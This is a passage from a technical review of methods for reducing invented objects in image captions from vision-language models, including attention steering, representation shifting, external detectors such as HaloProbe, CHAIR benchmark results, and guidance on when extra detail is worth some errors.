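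Changes in style can also affect errors. All five methods that Chen, Li and colleagues examined produced more descriptive words than ordinary sampling. In a separate test, they gave a model either a neutral opening or one with more adjectives but no additional objects, and compared continuations of equal length. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with an invented object from 20.0% to 31.7%. The share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed, which suggests that the increase came mostly from the model mentioning more objects.

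### Steering attention and internal representations

Other methods change the model's internal calculations as it writes. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, noticed that models attend more to an image when someone requests a caption than when someone asks another question about it. Their method has three steps:

1. They give a model 1,000 image questions, each with and without a caption request, and find the attention heads whose outputs best distinguish the two cases.
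2. For each of these heads, they calculate the average difference between the two outputs.
3. When the model is in use, they add a multiple of this difference to the head's output.

This reduced the two CHAIR rates for captions by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*. Their method calculates the median attention score for each part of the image and strengthens the parts with high medians in heads that deviate from the others. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 20.4%, with an F1 score of 76.4%. The unmodified model scored about 75% in Zohrabi and colleagues' tests, so any loss of coverage was probably small.

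The apparent attention deficit largely disappears when researchers account for word position and repetition, so these results do not show that too little attention to the image caused the errors. Stronger attention may also have side effects that CHAIR does not detect. Zohrabi and colleagues compared 500 LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with and without an attention intervention. With the intervention, the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average, and the number of different words fell from 54 to 49. In an extreme case, the model repeatedly described a pan of food as "rice pilaf with rice and rice pilaf". Xu and colleagues designed their gentler adjustment to avoid such disruption, but a high F1 score does not show that the writing is fluent.

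Zhao and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal representations of the text and image. They use 5,000 images, each with a faithful and a hallucinated description, to find directions in which the representations differ, then shift new representations towards the faithful ones. This cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 51.4% to 29.2%. In average ratings from GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5's output rose from 5.72 to 6.77 for accuracy but fell from 6.09 to 5.81 for detail. Both ratings rose for the other two models. The method also reduced LLaVA-1.5's text generation speed by about a fifth.

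### Correcting text with an external check

A correction step edits the output and leaves the original model unchanged. Woodpecker uses separate vision models to check the objects and other claims in a finished caption against the image, then has a language model rewrite the caption. Woodpecker can therefore replace wrong details as well as delete them, but only where the checking models are more reliable than the captioning model.

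Zohrabi and colleagues used their detector, HaloProbe, in two ways. In the first, it marks objects in a finished caption that are probably not in the image, and GPT-5 deletes them and repairs the grammar. GPT-5 receives only the text, so it cannot check whether a marked object is real. For LLaVA-1.5, the detector wrongly marked about 4% of the mentions of real objects.

In the second, the captioning model writes five possible continuations of up to 20 tokens, HaloProbe scores them, and the system keeps the one with the lowest score and repeats. The score adds one point for each object that is probably invented and subtracts 0.1 for each one that is probably real, plus smaller terms for the detector's confidence. Without the subtraction, a continuation that named no objects would always be among the best. Generating five candidates takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

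Most of the 2026 experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and other older models, but Zohrabi and colleagues also tested two newer ones.

| Model | Method | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | greedy decoding | 24.8% | 8.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | greedy decoding, then editing | 12.2% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | beam search | 25.8% | 7.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | beam search with HaloProbe | 15.6% | 4.9% | 75.2% |
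| InternVL3.5 | greedy decoding | 31.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | greedy decoding, then editing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | beam search | 34.6% | 9.5% | 73.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | beam search with HaloProbe | 15.0% | 5.2% | 74.0% |

Both uses cut the share of captions with an invented object by about 40% or more, and F1 never fell. However, coverage can fall slightly even when F1 is unchanged. For Qwen3-VL with greedy decoding, judging by the CHAIRᵢ scores, precision rose from 92.0% to 95.7% after editing. Since F1 stayed at 74.6%, coverage must have fallen from about 63% to 61%. These figures are approximate because the two measures may treat repeated objects differently, but the loss is modest for such a large drop in errors.

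The results are less conclusive about objects in general. HaloProbe was trained on CHAIR's labels and then scored with CHAIR. The detector may have learned some of CHAIR's labelling mistakes, and the scores do not show whether it would catch invented objects outside the 80 categories. A test with human judges or a wider vocabulary would settle this. Both models are also fairly small and open, so the largest commercial models may benefit less.

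### When detail is worth some errors

Reducing errors is not always worth the lost detail. In the kitchen example, suppose each real object adds one point to a caption's value to a reader and each invented one subtracts c points. The detailed caption is worth 7 − c and the short one 4, so the detailed caption is better if c is less than 3.

The same reasoning applies to a single doubtful object. If the probability that it is in the picture is p, mentioning it is worthwhile when

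p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If the penalty for mentioning an invented object equals the reward for mentioning a real one, the system should mention any object that is more likely than not to be there. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the system should be at least 90% sure. The weights in HaloProbe's beam search imply a penalty of ten times the reward and a threshold of about 91%, ignoring the terms for confidence. A developer can change this ratio for a particular use.

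Detailed captions suit tasks in which missing an object causes problems and checking a mention is easy. In a searchable photo archive, omitting a bench from a caption may mean that nobody finds the right photograph, while inventing one only adds a wrong photograph to the results, which the user can dismiss at a glance. Detailed captions also suit drafts that an editor will compare with the picture before publication.

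Precision matters more when the reader will act on the text without seeing the source. Misreporting the dose on a medicine label is much worse than asking the user to photograph the label again. Rebuffel and colleagues cite research in which users of data-to-text systems cared more about reliability than readability. This finding supports accepting stiff prose, but not leaving out important facts, such as a hurricane in a weather forecast.

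Blind readers differ in how they want to balance detail against reliability, and the same reader may want more detail for a holiday photograph than for a pill bottle. An application could start with a short description of what it can identify reliably, then offer further details on request and mark any that are uncertain. This would avoid setting one threshold of certainty for everyone.

### Choosing a remedy from the cause

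Tests that help identify the cause of an error also narrow the choice of remedy. If the unsupported details resemble those in the training texts or the examples in a prompt, the developer should edit or label those texts first. Penalizing disagreement between copies of the model would do little here, because all the copies tend to add the same kind of detail.

When a system writes from records, changing or deleting one field can show which kind of error it makes. If it states a cuisine when that field is empty, it needs a rule that omits the cuisine, and a template for that one sentence may be enough. If it ignores a field that is present or gives a player's points to a teammate, the record contains the correct value, so checking the text against the record afterward can catch the error. Training with swapped names may also help, but a copy mechanism alone will not, because the wrong value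 may have been copied accurately from another field.

If a captioning model still predicts the invented object when given a grey image, the easiest remedy is to request a shorter description. The next easiest are an external detector or one of the attention methods. If the model misidentifies the object even in a close-up, it probably needs a sharper image or a better vision component. Contrastive decoding cannot supply a detail that the model fails to extract from the clear image. The application should check for missing or unreadable images before it requests a caption.

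Developers testing any remedy should include, as a control, the original model with greedy decoding and an instruction to write text as long as the remedy's output. If the control makes as few errors and covers as much of the source, the remedy has only made the text shorter.
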